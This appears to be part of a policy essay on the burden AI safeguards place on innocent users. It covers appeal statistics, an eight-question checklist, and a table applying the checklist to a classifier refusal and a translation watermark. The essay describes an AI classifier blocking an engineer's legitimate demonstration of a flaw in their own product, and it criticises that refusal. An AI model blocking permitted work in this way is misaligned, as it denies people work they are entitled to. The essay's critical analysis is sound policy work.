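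A provider that blocks lawful opinions to protect others should have to say who those people are and why they can't protect themselves. Readers can ignore, answer or report a political post, whereas a hospital can't stop malware in those ways. Mass-produced false posts are a more serious threat, but limiting volume would deal with them better than banning a subject.

### What appeal figures can reveal

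An appeal gives one person a new decision, while feedback only helps the provider improve the system. After the June episode, Anthropic invited users to click a thumbs-down button when Fable wrongly flagged a request, and offered an appeal form for API requests. It said the reports would help tune the classifiers. That may prevent similar mistakes later, but it does little for a user who needs an answer right away.

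Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2025. About 5% of banned users appealed, and about 3% of the appeals succeeded, so the company reversed roughly one ban in 690.

A low rate of overturned bans could mean that nearly all the bans were right, or that reviewers rarely admit mistakes. Many people with spam accounts wouldn't bother to appeal, and some innocent users may give up too. A provider could find out more by having independent reviewers judge a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. It should also publish how long appeals take. Anthropic's promise to reply as soon as it can doesn't set a deadline.

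### A checklist for one refusal and one watermark

Before accepting a safeguard that burdens innocent users, a company or regulator should ask:

1. Who benefits? The answer should name a group of people, and "safety" isn't one. If the provider itself gains, it should admit it.
2. What evidence is there that these people would otherwise suffer harm, after subtracting attackers who would succeed with another tool?
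3. Would a less burdensome measure protect them about as well?
4. Does the user get notice each time the safeguard acts?
5. Is the stated reason true, and does it avoid accusing people the provider merely can't identify?
6. Can a user get a new decision from a person, by a deadline that suits the work?
7. Has an outsider with access to the data checked both missed harm and false alarms?
8. When does the safeguard end unless the provider renews it? Anthropic loosened Fable's biology blocks in August, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported. An end date would force such a review even if nobody complained.

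The table applies these questions to two cases. In one, Fable's classifier stops an engineer from proving that a flaw in their own product is real. In the other, Claude watermarks a paper that a researcher wrote in Spanish and asked it to translate.

| Test | The refusal | The watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | People whose systems an intruder might attack | Readers who want to know whether AI wrote a text |
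| Evidence of harm | Strong for difficult exploits, weak where other models can do the same task | Plausible for mass-produced fakes, weak for an honest translation |
| Least burdensome measure | Partly: verified access exists but takes days | Partly: the text reads just as well, but the mark can't distinguish translation from invention |
| Notice | Yes, the user sees the fallback | Partly: Anthropic explains the mark publicly, but readers of the paper can't see it |
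| Reasons | Partly: the user learns the category, which may sound like an accusation | Yes: European law requires marking |
| Appeal | Weak: users can report a mistake, but with no guaranteed deadline | Weak: the researcher would have to persuade whoever misread the mark |
| Outside review | Partly: outsiders have tested its resistance to attack, while Anthropic measures false alarms | Partly: approved researchers and regulators can use the detector |
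| End date | Should come up for review whenever a comparable model appears | Depends on lawmakers, who should review the duty |

The refusal is defensible when Fable can do something dangerous that freely available models can't. Refusing a simple demonstration that any of those models could write fails the second test, so Anthropic should allow such demonstrations. If a request is still blocked, an engineer with proof of ownership should be able to get a decision within hours, because the flaw stays unfixed while they wait.

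The watermark is only a clue to a text's origin, so a journal that questions the translated paper should tell the researcher what the detector found, accept the Spanish draft as evidence and have someone other than the accuser decide. Anthropic could make those steps a condition of access to its detector. The researcher would still bear a small burden for readers' benefit, but could no longer lose a publication because of the watermark alone.
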